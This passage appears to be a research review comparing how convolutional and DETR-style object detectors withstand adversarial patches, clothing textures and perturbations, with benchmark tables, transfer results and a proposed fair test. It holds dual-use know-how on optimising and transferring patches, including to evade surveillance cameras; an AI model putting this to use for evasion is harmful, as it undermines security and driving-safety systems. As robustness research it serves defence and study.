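Wang and colleagues conclude that RT-DETR is better at recognising objects despite the patches, while YOLO11 is more resistant to misclassification. Their abstract does not define either of the two counts, and the accuracy scores are also ambiguous because APRICOT has labels for the patches but not for the real objects around them. If the scores rely on those labels, reporting a patch as the class it imitates counts as correct, so a higher score means that the attack worked better. If Wang and colleagues labelled the real objects themselves, a higher score means that the detector performed better. Either way, the scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.02.

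The counts of robust detections exceed the number of photographs, each of which contains a single patch. They must therefore include several boxes from some photographs, and probably many boxes on real objects. If robust detections and misclassifications together cover all the boxes in question, misclassifications make up 10% of the total for YOLO11 and 22% for RT-DETR. RT-DETR had 3.3 times as many misclassifications as YOLO11 but only 1.3 times as many robust detections, so its larger number of boxes cannot fully explain this gap.

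Even so, the patches may not have caused the extra errors. APRICOT has no photographs of the same scenes without patches, so the number of mistakes each detector would have made anyway is unknown. Braunegg and colleagues optimised the patches for three older convolutional detectors, so a patch made for RT-DETR might fool it far more often.

Fabrication patches optimised directly on DETR, RT-DETR or DINO appear to be rare, if they exist at all. Researchers have tested fabrication on DETR-style detectors much less than hiding, and have not shown that it is as easy as on convolutional detectors.

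## Which kind of detector holds up better under test

Which kind of network looks more robust can depend on the model used to make the patches. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested image classifiers with ten patches that other researchers had optimised on three convolutional networks. The transformer ViT-B classified 82.7% of the patched images correctly, compared with 60.9% for the convolutional ResNet-50. In Lovisotto and colleagues' white-box test, with the ordinary loss and a patch in the corner, ViT-B scored 3.1% and ResNet-50 scored 49.0%. Their attack was stronger because they tailored each patch to one image, but greater strength alone would not explain why the order reversed.

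The same caution applies to detectors, for example when researchers try a YOLO patch on DETR. When Kumar and Agarwal pasted their patches into COCO images, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell only from 36.88 to 33.62, and four recent YOLO models lost 3.0 to 4.4 points. They tested no DETR-style detector. Patches optimised on detectors have done far more damage to both families.

### Published patterns on 48 detectors

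*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test that includes both families. It covers 23 published physical attacks and 48 detectors, with the attacks rendered in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every attack in the main test appears in the same 7,200 views, which combine ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera angles with several places and objects. Researchers can hardly repeat conditions this exactly with real photographs.

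Lian and colleagues took the patterns from earlier papers and did not optimise them again for the 48 detectors, so the benchmark measures transfer. The patterns include the patch that Thys and colleagues made for YOLOv2, and others designed to fool depth estimation or detectors for aerial photographs. The results are also better evidence about adversarial textures than about small patches, because the vehicle camouflage covers the car and the researchers spread the flat patches for people over the whole body to strengthen them.

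The table shows results for ACTIVE, one of the strongest vehicle attacks in the benchmark, with random noise on the car as a control. AP and recall use an IoU threshold of 0.5 and run from 0 to 100. DDQ is a later DETR-style detector that filters out near-duplicate queries.

| Detector | AP, clean | AP, noise | AP, ACTIVE | Recall, clean | Recall, noise | Recall, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
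| YOLOv5 | 88.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 90.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 84.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 74.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |
| Conditional DETR | 79.3 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 96.2 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Deformable DETR | 82.7 | 64.2 | 37.1 | 95.4 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| DAB-DETR | 83.8 | 39.1 | 19.4 | 98.0 | 90.9 | 92.8 |
| DINO | 78.0 | 35.1 | 23.6 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 88.3 |
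| DDQ | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 97.2 |

Neither convolutional nor transformer-based detectors are consistently more robust. The YOLO models had the highest AP by a wide margin. The original DETR had the lowest, with Faster R-CNN not far above it, and the later DETR-style detectors scored between these two and the YOLO models.

Random noise, used as a control, lowered DETR's recall by 42 points, and ACTIVE lowered it by only another 10, so much of DETR's loss was not due to adversarial optimisation. Faster R-CNN lost 37 points to the noise and another 21 to ACTIVE. Without the control, both detectors would seem to have lost about two thirds of their recall to the attack.

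AP and recall can also differ widely for the same detector. Under ACTIVE, DINO had a recall of 88.3 but an AP of only 23.6. Lian and colleagues prefer recall because it gives the share of objects found. They describe the 0.5 in these metrics as a confidence threshold, but in standard COCO scoring it is an IoU threshold. A box with very low confidence can still count towards recall. DINO probably still drew boxes around most of the cars but gave them lower confidence than many false boxes. At a normal confidence threshold, many of those cars could go undetected.

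The attacks on people were weaker. AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for clothes, was the most effective. It lowered AP from 55.3 to 34.3 for DETR, from 54.1 to 34.1 for Faster R-CNN, from 48.1 to 35.0 for YOLOv5, and only from 43.4 to 40.5 for YOLOv8. Random noise lowered DETR's AP on people by less than 6 points, so the extreme sensitivity to noise that DETR showed on cars does not extend to every object.

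Lian and colleagues suggest that DDQ resists attacks well because attention captures relationships across the whole image. That explanation is hard to accept because the original DETR, which uses dense attention, had the lowest AP of all under ACTIVE. How DDQ chooses queries or how it was trained could matter just as much.

### The sticker test of 2023

Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023) made an earlier and much smaller comparison in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*. They pasted an adversarial sticker of random size at random positions into 128 COCO images. With the sticker, YOLOv5 had an mAP of 54.8, DETR 51.2 and Faster R-CNN 49.5. They report that all three used a ResNet-101 backbone, although YOLOv5 normally comes with a different one.

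These scores do not show which detectors are more robust, because the paper reports no scores for the same images without the sticker and does not identify the model used to make the sticker. DETR's score with the sticker is higher than the 43.5 the paper reports for the same version on clean COCO validation images, so the 128 images must have been unusually easy. Differences of 2 to 5 points on so small a sample could also be due to chance.

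In one image, DETR labelled the sticker a person with 96% confidence. Zou and colleagues found that a sticker did not stop the detector from finding objects it didn't overlap, whereas Attention-Fool used a patch in the corner to hide objects far from it. These results are compatible if the sticker was not optimised to attract attention from the rest of the image.

Their other tests help separate adversarial effects from ordinary ones. DETR performed slightly better with missing information, keeping an mAP of 34.2 when they blacked out a random 20% of each image, compared with 30.4 for YOLOv5 and 29.9 for Faster R-CNN. But it generally did worse than YOLOv5 on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, hurt it most. As the noise increased, attention from a point near a cat shrank to the pixels around that point, and the encoder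 no longer connected it with the cat. A similar failure might explain why random noise on cars harmed DETR so much in *PADetBench*.

Zou and colleagues also found that about 7.5% of DETR's confident predictions came from one of its 100 queries. Removing that query's output lowered mAP from 43.5 to 36.7 on the ResNet-101 version. They argue that this dependence makes DETR easier to attack, but they did not try to suppress the query with a patch. If they had, another query might have made those predictions instead.

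In *How the Architectural Design of the Detection Model Can Enhance the Effect*, Thomas, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues (2026) study nearly the same models: YOLOv8, SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR. In the abstract, they report a substantial loss of performance for YOLOv8 and promise to explain why each design fails. They give no figures or ranking there and do not say where the patches came from, so the abstract cannot settle which kind of detector is more robust.

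### Patches made with knowledge of the detector

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a matched white-box patch test in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They attacked person detectors on the INRIA photographs with AdvPatch, the method of Thys and colleagues. One patch had to work on all images, and the attacker had full access to the detector and to any defence in front of it.

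Their defence looks for the strong local contrasts that are typical of adversarial patches. It converts the image to greyscale and compares the pixels in each block of 2 by 2. If the top row has values $a$ and $b$ and the bottom row $c$ and $d$, the three differences are

$$\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad \tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad \tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

A uniform block gives zero for all three values, while a block with a black left half and a white right half gives 1 for one of them. The defence combines the three values into one strength, averages it over neighbouring blocks and blurs the image wherever that average exceeds 0.17. It repeats this at coarser scales to catch larger patterns. It also runs the detector on several versions of the image and merges the boxes with non-maximum suppression.

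The table gives AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Adversarial training means the detector also learned from images with faint adversarial noise.

| Detector | Training | No patch | AdvPatch | AdvPatch, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Standard | 96.21 | 36.99 | 58.78 |
| RF-DETR | Standard | – | 72.74 | 89.24 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | 95.96 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
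| FCOS | Adversarial | 93.87 | 30.54 | 77.52 |
| YOLOv8 | Adversarial | 66.25 | 38.32 | 60.49 |

Without the defence, RF-DETR scored 36 points higher than the standard Faster R-CNN. According to the paper, RF-DETR was attacked in the same setting as Faster R-CNN, which implies that the patch was optimised on RF-DETR itself. This is the best available sign that a modern DETR-style detector can resist a patch made for it better than an old convolutional detector can. It does not show that attention is the reason, because RF-DETR also has a much newer backbone with extensive pretraining, and the attack had no loss aimed at its attention. A modern YOLO with standard training would have been a fairer comparison, but Zhang and colleagues report results for YOLOv8 and the one-stage convolutional detector FCOS only after adversarial training.

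The defended scores are even less certain. For Faster R-CNN, the researchers tried three ways around the defence and reported the most damaging. Two left an AP of about 72. The third kept the patch's pixel values within a range of 0.17, so that the defence could not detect them, and left an AP of 58.78. The paper does not say whether they tried all three on RF-DETR, so its AP of 89.24 may not be the worst case.

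Zhang and colleagues also show that a transferred attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is, even when the architecture stays the same. The adversarially trained Faster R-CNN had an AP of 99.01 on videos of people wearing AdvTexture clothes made for the undefended Faster R-CNN. Its AP was 29.08 when the researchers optimised textures on the adversarially trained model and tested them digitally. Part of the difference arises because printing and filming weaken an attack, but a detector's success against a patch made for another model is still poor evidence that it would resist a patch optimised against it.

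MohajerAnsari and colleagues used a search that adapted patches to each detector. Their attacks succeeded less often on the transformer YOLOS than on YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, which is consistent with the RF-DETR result, although their Faster R-CNN figures are doubtful.

### The same white-box attack on both families

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* applies one white-box method, called AFOG, to 12 DETR-style and other transformer-based detectors and to three convolutional ones. AFOG adds faint noise to the whole image instead of a patch. In round $k$, the attacked image is

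$$x_k=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x+A_k\odot P_k\right)$$

where $P_k$ is the noise, $A_k$ is a map that gives each pixel a weight, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The function $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits the total change to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255. The attack updates both the noise and the map from the detector's box and class losses for ten rounds. The map belongs to the attack, so the method doesn't require a detector that uses attention.

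| Detector | Test images | Clean mAP | AFOG | AFOG, hiding version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | COCO | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Deformable DETR | COCO | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| AlignDETR | COCO | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DETA | COCO | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| YOLOv3 | Pascal VOC | 83.43 | 2.28 | – |
| SSD | Pascal VOC | 76.11 | 0.50 | – |
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 67.37 | 2.38 | – |

Both kinds of detector failed almost completely. The convolutional detectors scored slightly lower after the attack, but the datasets differ, and VOC evaluations usually count a detection as correct at an IoU of only 0.5. The paper's text also gives slightly different results for YOLOv3 (2.62) and Faster R-CNN (2.07). Because both kinds detected almost nothing after the attack, these small differences don't show which design holds up better.

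AlignDETR and DETA, two later relatives of DETR, are more robust to the standard version of the attack because it is poorly suited to them. When the attack's target is an image with no objects, AlignDETR's mAP falls to 1.6 and DETA's to 3.7. A patch test that uses only one loss could similarly overstate a detector's robustness.

The result applies only partly to patches. AFOG changes the whole image, so it does not test how a small patch affects distant objects in each design.

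### Backbone or detection head

If the backbone mattered most, comparing YOLO with DETR would mainly compare their feature extractors. *PADetBench* allows a rough check because four of its detectors combine different backbones with the detection head of RetinaNet, a one-stage convolutional detector. Two of these backbones, PVT and PVTv2, are transformers, and Lian and colleagues count the detectors that use them as transformer-based although the head is convolutional. The table gives AP for cars.

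| Backbone of RetinaNet | Type | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 85.0 | 51.1 | 34.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Convolutional | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| PVT-Tiny | Transformer | 82.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 |
| PVTv2-B0 | Transformer | 84.5 | 66.6 | 49.4 |

Under ACTIVE, results differed by up to 16 points between backbones, but whether a backbone was convolutional or a transformer mattered little. One backbone of each type ended near 35, and one of each type ended near 50.

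The benchmark also includes 15 one-stage convolutional detectors and six DETR-style detectors that use a ResNet-50 backbone. Under ACTIVE, the convolutional detectors have a median AP of 34.9 (range 20.2 to 47.4), and the DETR-style detectors have a median of 30.4 (range 4.8 to 45.7). Their medians on clean images are 83.0 and 80.1, respectively. The two families therefore score similarly when they share a backbone, so the large advantage of the YOLO models over DETR must come partly from their backbones, their training or other parts of their design.

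In these figures, scores vary more among heads than among backbones, which suggests that the head matters at least as much as the backbone. But the comparison has 21 detectors with ResNet-50 and only four backbones for RetinaNet, so the heads would probably show a wider range anyway. The detectors also differ in how long they were trained.

In white-box tests, Zhang and colleagues used adversarially trained versions of Faster R-CNN and FCOS from earlier work by Li and colleagues. Both detectors have ResNet-50 backbones, yet Faster R-CNN scored 25 points higher than FCOS under the AdvPatch attack. When Zhang's group applied the same training recipe to YOLOv8, its usual backbone caused a severe trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, so they replaced that backbone with ResNet-50. The backbone can therefore limit how much a detector gains from adversarial training, even if it does not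 determine the final ranking.

The backbone made little difference to accuracy under AFOG. With DINO's detection head, a plain vision transformer scored an mAP of 3.8 and the convolutional ConvNeXt scored 3.9. EVA, a backbone with about a billion parameters, did best at 12.2, but it scored only 4.1 under the hiding version of AFOG.

### Other differences that can look like robustness

Training length varies widely in *PADetBench*. The YOLO models trained for 300 to 500 epochs (passes through the training images), while Faster R-CNN and DINO trained for 12. The original DETR trained for 150 epochs, compared with 500 in Carion and colleagues' longest schedule, and this shorter training may be one reason for its low clean score. Long training cannot fully explain good results, because DDQ and the EfficientNet version of RetinaNet did fairly well after 12 epochs.

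Input size changes how much of the network a patch can influence. A patch one-tenth the width of the image covers 42 pixels in a 416-pixel image and 128 pixels in a 1,280-pixel one. On a feature map with cells 32 pixels wide, it spans just over one cell in the smaller image and four in the larger. The larger image gives the attacker more pixels to optimise, but it also gives the detector more detail of the object. Zhang and colleagues resized all their images to 416 pixels. The YOLOv5 in *PADetBench* is a variant meant for high-resolution images, which makes its results hard to compare with DETR's.

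When detectors differ in clean accuracy, their robustness ranking can depend on which measure a paper reports. Among Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained models, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 55.46 under AdvPatch and YOLOv8 had 38.32, so Faster R-CNN seems more robust. But Faster R-CNN lost 40.5 points from its clean score and YOLOv8 lost only 27.9, which seems to favour YOLOv8. As a share of the clean score, the two were equal, each keeping 57.8%.

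Patch size can hide or create a difference between detectors. Against a larger patch designed for a T-shirt, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 9.59 and FCOS 7.17, so the 25-point gap under AdvPatch shrank to about 2. The standard Faster R-CNN fell to 8.93. RF-DETR's good score against the smaller patch is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a larger one.

A comparison that uses many patches is still biased if researchers optimised all of them on the same family of detectors, as in the APRICOT comparison of YOLO11 and RT-DETR.

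### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison could start with Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, with the same pretrained ResNet-50 backbone, training images and input size. Both use features at several scales, so neither would have an obvious advantage on small objects. Training each until its accuracy stopped improving would be fairer than giving both the same number of epochs, because they converge at different speeds. A second pair with a modern backbone would show whether the result holds for current detectors.

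The researchers would then optimise a separate patch for each detector, with the same area, positions and number of steps. They would need to try several losses and random starting patterns, and report the most damaging result for each detector. For Deformable DETR, the losses should include one that redirects its sampling points. AFOG could be a common starting point. Setting its map $A$ to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and allowing any valid colour, would turn it into a patch attack that works on both detectors.

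The test should score only objects that both detectors find without a patch, at confidence thresholds that give both the same number of false detections on clean images. Random-noise and plain patches of the same size would serve as controls. The test could show whether the detector's design matters when the backbone and the attacker's knowledge are equal, if it used a few thousand images and reported separate results for patches on objects and patches away from them.

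## Whether a patch made for one kind of detector works on the other

Someone who prints a patch to evade a surveillance camera rarely knows which detector analyses the footage. They can test trial patches on the detector itself, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues did, but only if they can submit images and read the scores. Otherwise they have to develop the patch on a different detector, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. How well patches transfer between convolutional and DETR-style detectors also matters to defenders, because if they transfer freely, replacing one kind of detector with the other, or running both, offers little protection.

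### How to read a transfer matrix

Transfer studies usually present their results as a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each victim. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), which introduced the AdvTexture clothing pattern, includes such a matrix. The researchers made clothes to fool four convolutional detectors and tested footage of people wearing them on six. Each entry is the average attack success rate, in percent, over 192 frames.

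| Clothes made on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 | 0.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 69.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 57.5 |

Entries where the surrogate and the victim are the same detector are white-box results, and the rest measure transfer. Each row shows how widely one pattern works, and each column shows how easily different patterns fool one victim. Clothes designed to fool Faster R-CNN also fooled the five other detectors 66% of the time on average, compared with 14% for clothes designed to fool YOLOv2.

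The success rate of a patch made on detector $i$ and tested on detector $j$ can be split into parts:

$$S_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+r_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ measures how good a surrogate detector $i$ is, $b_j$ measures how easy detector $j$ is to fool, and $r_{ij}$ is whatever is special about the pair. The difference between the two directions is then

$$S_{ij}-S_{ji}=(a_i-a_j)+(b_j-b_i)+(r_{ij}-r_{ji})$$

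Patches can transfer better in one direction than the other just because one detector is more useful for designing patches or harder to fool, even when both are convolutional. Clothes designed to fool Faster R-CNN also fooled YOLOv2 61.7% of the time, but clothes designed to fool YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which presents the TriPatch attack, the table's labels conflict with the text over which axis shows the detector being attacked. For YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, the mAP on INRIA is 1.15 in one direction and 44.25 in the other. The 1.15 means that the YOLOv2 patch nearly disabled Faster R-CNN if the labels are right, or that the Faster R-CNN patch nearly disabled YOLOv2 if the text is. The text is probably right, because it would mean that five of the eight detectors were damaged most by the patch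 made for them, as one would expect, rather than only one.

Each victim also needs its own control. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a study of image segmentation models, compares every result with a control of the same size on the same victim, so that the effect of covering something isn't counted as transfer. The colour of a control can matter too. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) found that all 28 of their detectors were sensitive to a plain mid-grey patch. They suspect this is because images are often padded with the same grey during training.

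Success rates are also hard to compare across studies that treat misplaced boxes differently. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) ignores a box only if its IoU with the person is below 0.1, whereas Cheng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5.

### YOLO and Deformable DETR in the AdvSerial tests

Huang and colleagues made AdvSerial clothing patterns on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, then tested them on the other detectors. The patterns cover about 85% of the body, so the results may not hold for small patches.

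| Pattern made on | Tested on | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10 to 74.67 |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19 to 61.90 |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81 to 29.90 |

On Faster R-CNN, the control patterns (plain white, grey and random noise) had success rates of 5.5% to 6.3%, so the lowest figure, 3.81%, means no transfer. On YOLOv2, the same controls scored 13% to 17%, far below the 74% that the Deformable DETR pattern achieved on YOLO models. Huang and colleagues report no controls for Deformable DETR, so the 16.19% success rate there might mostly reflect objects the detector would have missed anyway.

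They conclude that patterns exploit the built-in assumptions of one detector family, and that differences in detection heads and training objectives make transfer between families weaker and asymmetric. However, the families do not divide neatly into convolutional and attention-based detectors. Faster R-CNN is convolutional, like the YOLO models, but it resisted patterns made for YOLO more than the transformer-based Deformable DETR did.

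Transfer within the YOLO family also varied. The YOLOv5 pattern fooled YOLOv2 87.05% of the time, but the YOLOv2 pattern was much less effective against newer models. It left recall at 63.81% on YOLOv8n, 67.05% on YOLOv10n and 92.38% on YOLOv12n. YOLOv12 uses attention in its backbone, which might explain its resistance, but it is also the newest of the three.

### A conflicting figure for Faster R-CNN

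Another table in the same paper lists a success rate of 76.62% to 79.24% for the YOLOv2 pattern on Faster R-CNN, at IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but in the transfer matrix no YOLO pattern exceeds 29.90% on that detector. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The IoU threshold can't explain the difference, because the rate in the second table is still only 80.19% at a threshold of 0.7. A different confidence threshold could explain it, but the paper gives 0.5 for all its digital tests. The number of test images was probably also the same, since nearly all the percentages in both places correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525.

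The most likely explanation may be a labelling error. If the figures for Faster R-CNN came from the pattern made on Faster R-CNN, they would be white-box results, and rates near 80% would be unsurprising. Seven older patterns in the same table, all made on YOLOv2, reached only 20% to 30% on Faster R-CNN at a threshold of 0.5, similar to the best YOLO pattern in the matrix. But this is a guess, and if the table is correct, a YOLOv2 pattern fooled Faster R-CNN more often than any YOLO pattern fooled Deformable DETR.

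Other studies have found sharp differences in how well patches transfer between convolutional detectors, so the general point holds whichever figure is right. The AdvTexture clothes made on YOLOv2 failed completely on Faster R-CNN. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), which tests patches whose effect the attacker can switch, one attack made on YOLOv3 succeeded 50.0% of the time on YOLOv5 and 26.1% on EfficientDet, another convolutional detector.

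Faster R-CNN does not always resist YOLO patches, though. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to Faster R-CNN than the patch made for Faster R-CNN. Differences in test images, patch size and loss could all contribute to the conflicting results.

### Perturbations made on DETR

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* tests transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN, using faint whole-image changes instead of patches. Its attack on DETR's intermediate losses starts with a single step that lowers confidence in the correct classes at every decoder layer, then takes up to 200 more steps to minimise a weighted sum of four terms. One term keeps the image close to its starting point, and another pushes the final class prediction away from the correct answer. The other two increase the errors in box coordinates and IoU in the outputs of the final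 and intermediate layers.

The researchers define the transfer rate as

$$TR=\frac{\text{AP lost by the victim}}{\text{AP lost by the surrogate}}$$

On COCO, the attack lowered the AP of the ResNet-50 DETR from 42.0 to 8.4. Its transfer rate was between 87.1% and 99.5% on three other versions of DETR, but only 43.5% on Faster R-CNN, which still lost about 15 points of AP. The Localized Query Attack, which unlike this attack uses a patch, also transferred from DETR to related models.

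Part of the gap comes from the attack itself. Faster R-CNN has no decoder layers, so a loss designed around them may push the perturbation towards weaknesses that Faster R-CNN doesn't have. With a basic one-step attack, transfer rates from the ResNet-50 DETR were similar, at 71.8% on the ResNet-101 version and 66.9% on Faster R-CNN. The gap returned with a stronger multi-step attack, which had transfer rates of 106.2% and 54.8% respectively.

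Transfer rates also varied by dataset. Three standard attacks made on the ResNet-50 DETR transferred to Faster R-CNN at rates of 72% to 84% on KITTI's driving photographs, compared with 55% to 67% on COCO. A perturbation made on the higher-resolution DETR reached 105.9% on KITTI, meaning that Faster R-CNN lost more points of AP than the DETR did. However, Faster R-CNN had a clean AP of 55.3 and lost about a third of it, while DETR had a clean AP of 35.2 and lost half.

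The researchers attacked only one convolutional detector, Faster R-CNN, and made no perturbations on it to test on DETR. Their results therefore do not contradict AdvSerial's successful transfer from Deformable DETR to YOLO, and they cannot show whether perturbations transfer better in one direction than the other between DETR and Faster R-CNN.

### YOLO patterns on newer DETR-style detectors

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) give the most detailed figures for attacks on DETR-style detectors, in *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization*. They covered a simulated truck with textures made on one or more YOLO models and tested them on 8,000 rendered images. They made the three-model texture on YOLOv8n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv3. The table shows AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 100.

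| Victim | Random texture | Made on YOLOv8n | Made on three YOLO models |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10l | 57.4 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 63.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, improved version | 82.0 | 27.8 | 12.8 |
| RT-DETR | 79.6 | 45.2 | 27.2 |
| DINO | 71.9 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| DDQ | 66.9 | 20.3 | 8.4 |

Textures made on YOLO models can transfer to DETR-style detectors. The texture made on YOLOv8n alone was more effective against DINO and DDQ than against YOLOv10l, a newer YOLO model. RT-DETR was more resistant than DINO and DDQ, but it is hard to attribute this to its use of attention, because the two versions of Faster R-CNN also differed from each other by more than 20 points.

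Dimitriu and colleagues report a higher average AP for transformers than for the other groups, but they count RTMDet, a convolutional detector, among the transformers. This makes transformers look more resistant to the YOLOv8n texture, on which RTMDet had an AP of 45.1. Without RTMDet, the transformer average for that texture falls from 31.9 to 27.4. The textures also cover a whole vehicle, and the study includes no photographs of a real vehicle.

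Recent papers on transferable patches add little about transfer to DETR-style detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, test their AdvAD attack on YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and TriPatch was tested on seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues did test AdvTiles on Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR, but they highlight only transfers between convolutional detectors. A pattern made on YOLOv8 succeeded 75.8% of the time on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS.

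Huang and colleagues also tested patterns on Sparse4D-v3, a driving detector that uses queries and combines frames over time. It missed 36.01% of targets without a pattern and 65.84% with AdvSerial. AdvTshirt, an older pattern made on YOLOv2, raised the miss rate almost as much, to 64.61%, although they argue that older patterns transfer poorly to such a detector. AdvSerial lowered AP only from 59.97 to 51.91, a much smaller effect than the rise in missed targets suggests.

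Photographed trials provide even less evidence. Reports of the AdvAD, TriPatch and AdvTiles trials do not name a DETR-style detector among those attacked. Huang and colleagues filmed people wearing AdvSerial clothing from 5 to 30 metres away and tested several detectors, including Deformable DETR. At close range, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN detected people more reliably than the YOLO models did, and both got worse with distance. The paper does not make clear which pattern was used against each detector in this trial, so the results can't show whether a printed pattern transfers between the two kinds of detector.

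### Testing the explanations

Shared backbones are one possible reason for transfer, since detectors that extract similar features may have similar weaknesses. In the AdvSerial tests, however, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR differed widely in their resistance to YOLO patterns, although both have ResNet-50 backbones. The Deformable DETR pattern also worked on YOLO models, which have a different type of backbone, so transfer does not require a shared one.

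The DETR perturbations made with intermediate losses also transferred better from the ResNet-50 DETR to the ResNet-101 version than to a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. Similar features probably still help, since the AdvTexture clothes made on Faster R-CNN succeeded 90.0% of the time on RetinaNet, which has a single stage like YOLO but normally uses the same type of backbone as Faster R-CNN.

Another explanation is that convolutional detectors rely on texture and transformers on shape. A pattern made for YOLO might then exploit textures that have little effect on Deformable DETR, while a pattern that hides a person's shape from Deformable DETR might also work against YOLO. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found a texture bias in convolutional networks, but also newer work that found that these networks depend mainly on local shape. They designed AdvSerial to break up local shape, which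 might help it transfer between the two kinds of detector.

This explanation fits the lopsided results between YOLO and Deformable DETR but not the similar results among convolutional detectors. Deformable DETR's backbone is convolutional, so texture still affects the features its attention layers receive. None of these studies measured how much each detector relied on texture or shape. A direct test would be to repaint people with unfamiliar textures while keeping their outlines, then check whether the detectors least affected also resist YOLO patterns.

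Surrogate strength fits more of the evidence. A patch trained to defeat a difficult detector may have to disrupt features that many detectors use, while one trained on an easy detector may exploit only a quirk of that model. Faster R-CNN was a better surrogate than YOLOv2 for AdvTexture, and Deformable DETR was the better surrogate for AdvSerial. In a simulated test of AdvSerial, the pattern trained on Deformable DETR had a higher success rate than the one trained on YOLOv5 in all five kinds of weather, for example 79.17% against 68.06% in foggy rain. The table doesn't name the detector under attack, but the accompanying images show detections by YOLOv5. If it was YOLOv5, the pattern transferred from Deformable DETR beat the white-box pattern trained on YOLOv5 itself.

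Patches made on a transformer do not always transfer well to other detectors. Bayer and colleagues made ten patches on each of 28 detectors, including RT-DETR and many YOLO models, and tested all 280 patches on every detector. The RT-DETR patches transferred poorly, whereas AdvSerial found that patches made on Deformable DETR transferred well. The RT-DETR patches were weak even against RT-DETR itself, and patches from most of the YOLO groups harmed it more. The optimisation on RT-DETR therefore seems to have gone badly, so these results are weak evidence of how well a better-optimised RT-DETR patch would transfer. One possible cause is that the loss lowered only the highest class score in an image, so another query could still have detected the object.

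The size of the surrogate also matters, but its effect differed between the two studies that varied it. Bayer and colleagues found that larger models usually produced patches that transferred better, while Dimitriu and colleagues found that textures worked best on victims similar in size to the surrogate. Their texture made on YOLOv8n left a small RT-DETR with an AP of 31.6 and a large one with 50.3. The texture made on the much larger YOLOv8x left the small RT-DETR with 52.1 and the large one with 47.1.

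An attacker can optimise a patch on several surrogates instead of one. Dimitriu and colleagues' three-model texture lowered RT-DETR's AP by 18 points more than their texture made on YOLOv8n, even though all three surrogates were YOLO models. AdvAD combines YOLOv5 with Faster R-CNN and adjusts the weight of each during training. On COCO, SSD, which was not a surrogate, had an mAP of 32.08 with the AdvAD patch, 37.47 with an AdvPatch made on YOLOv5 and 56.89 with a grey patch. Dimitriu and colleagues propose adding transformers to the set of surrogates, but neither their experiments nor those on AdvAD combine convolutional and DETR-style surrogates.
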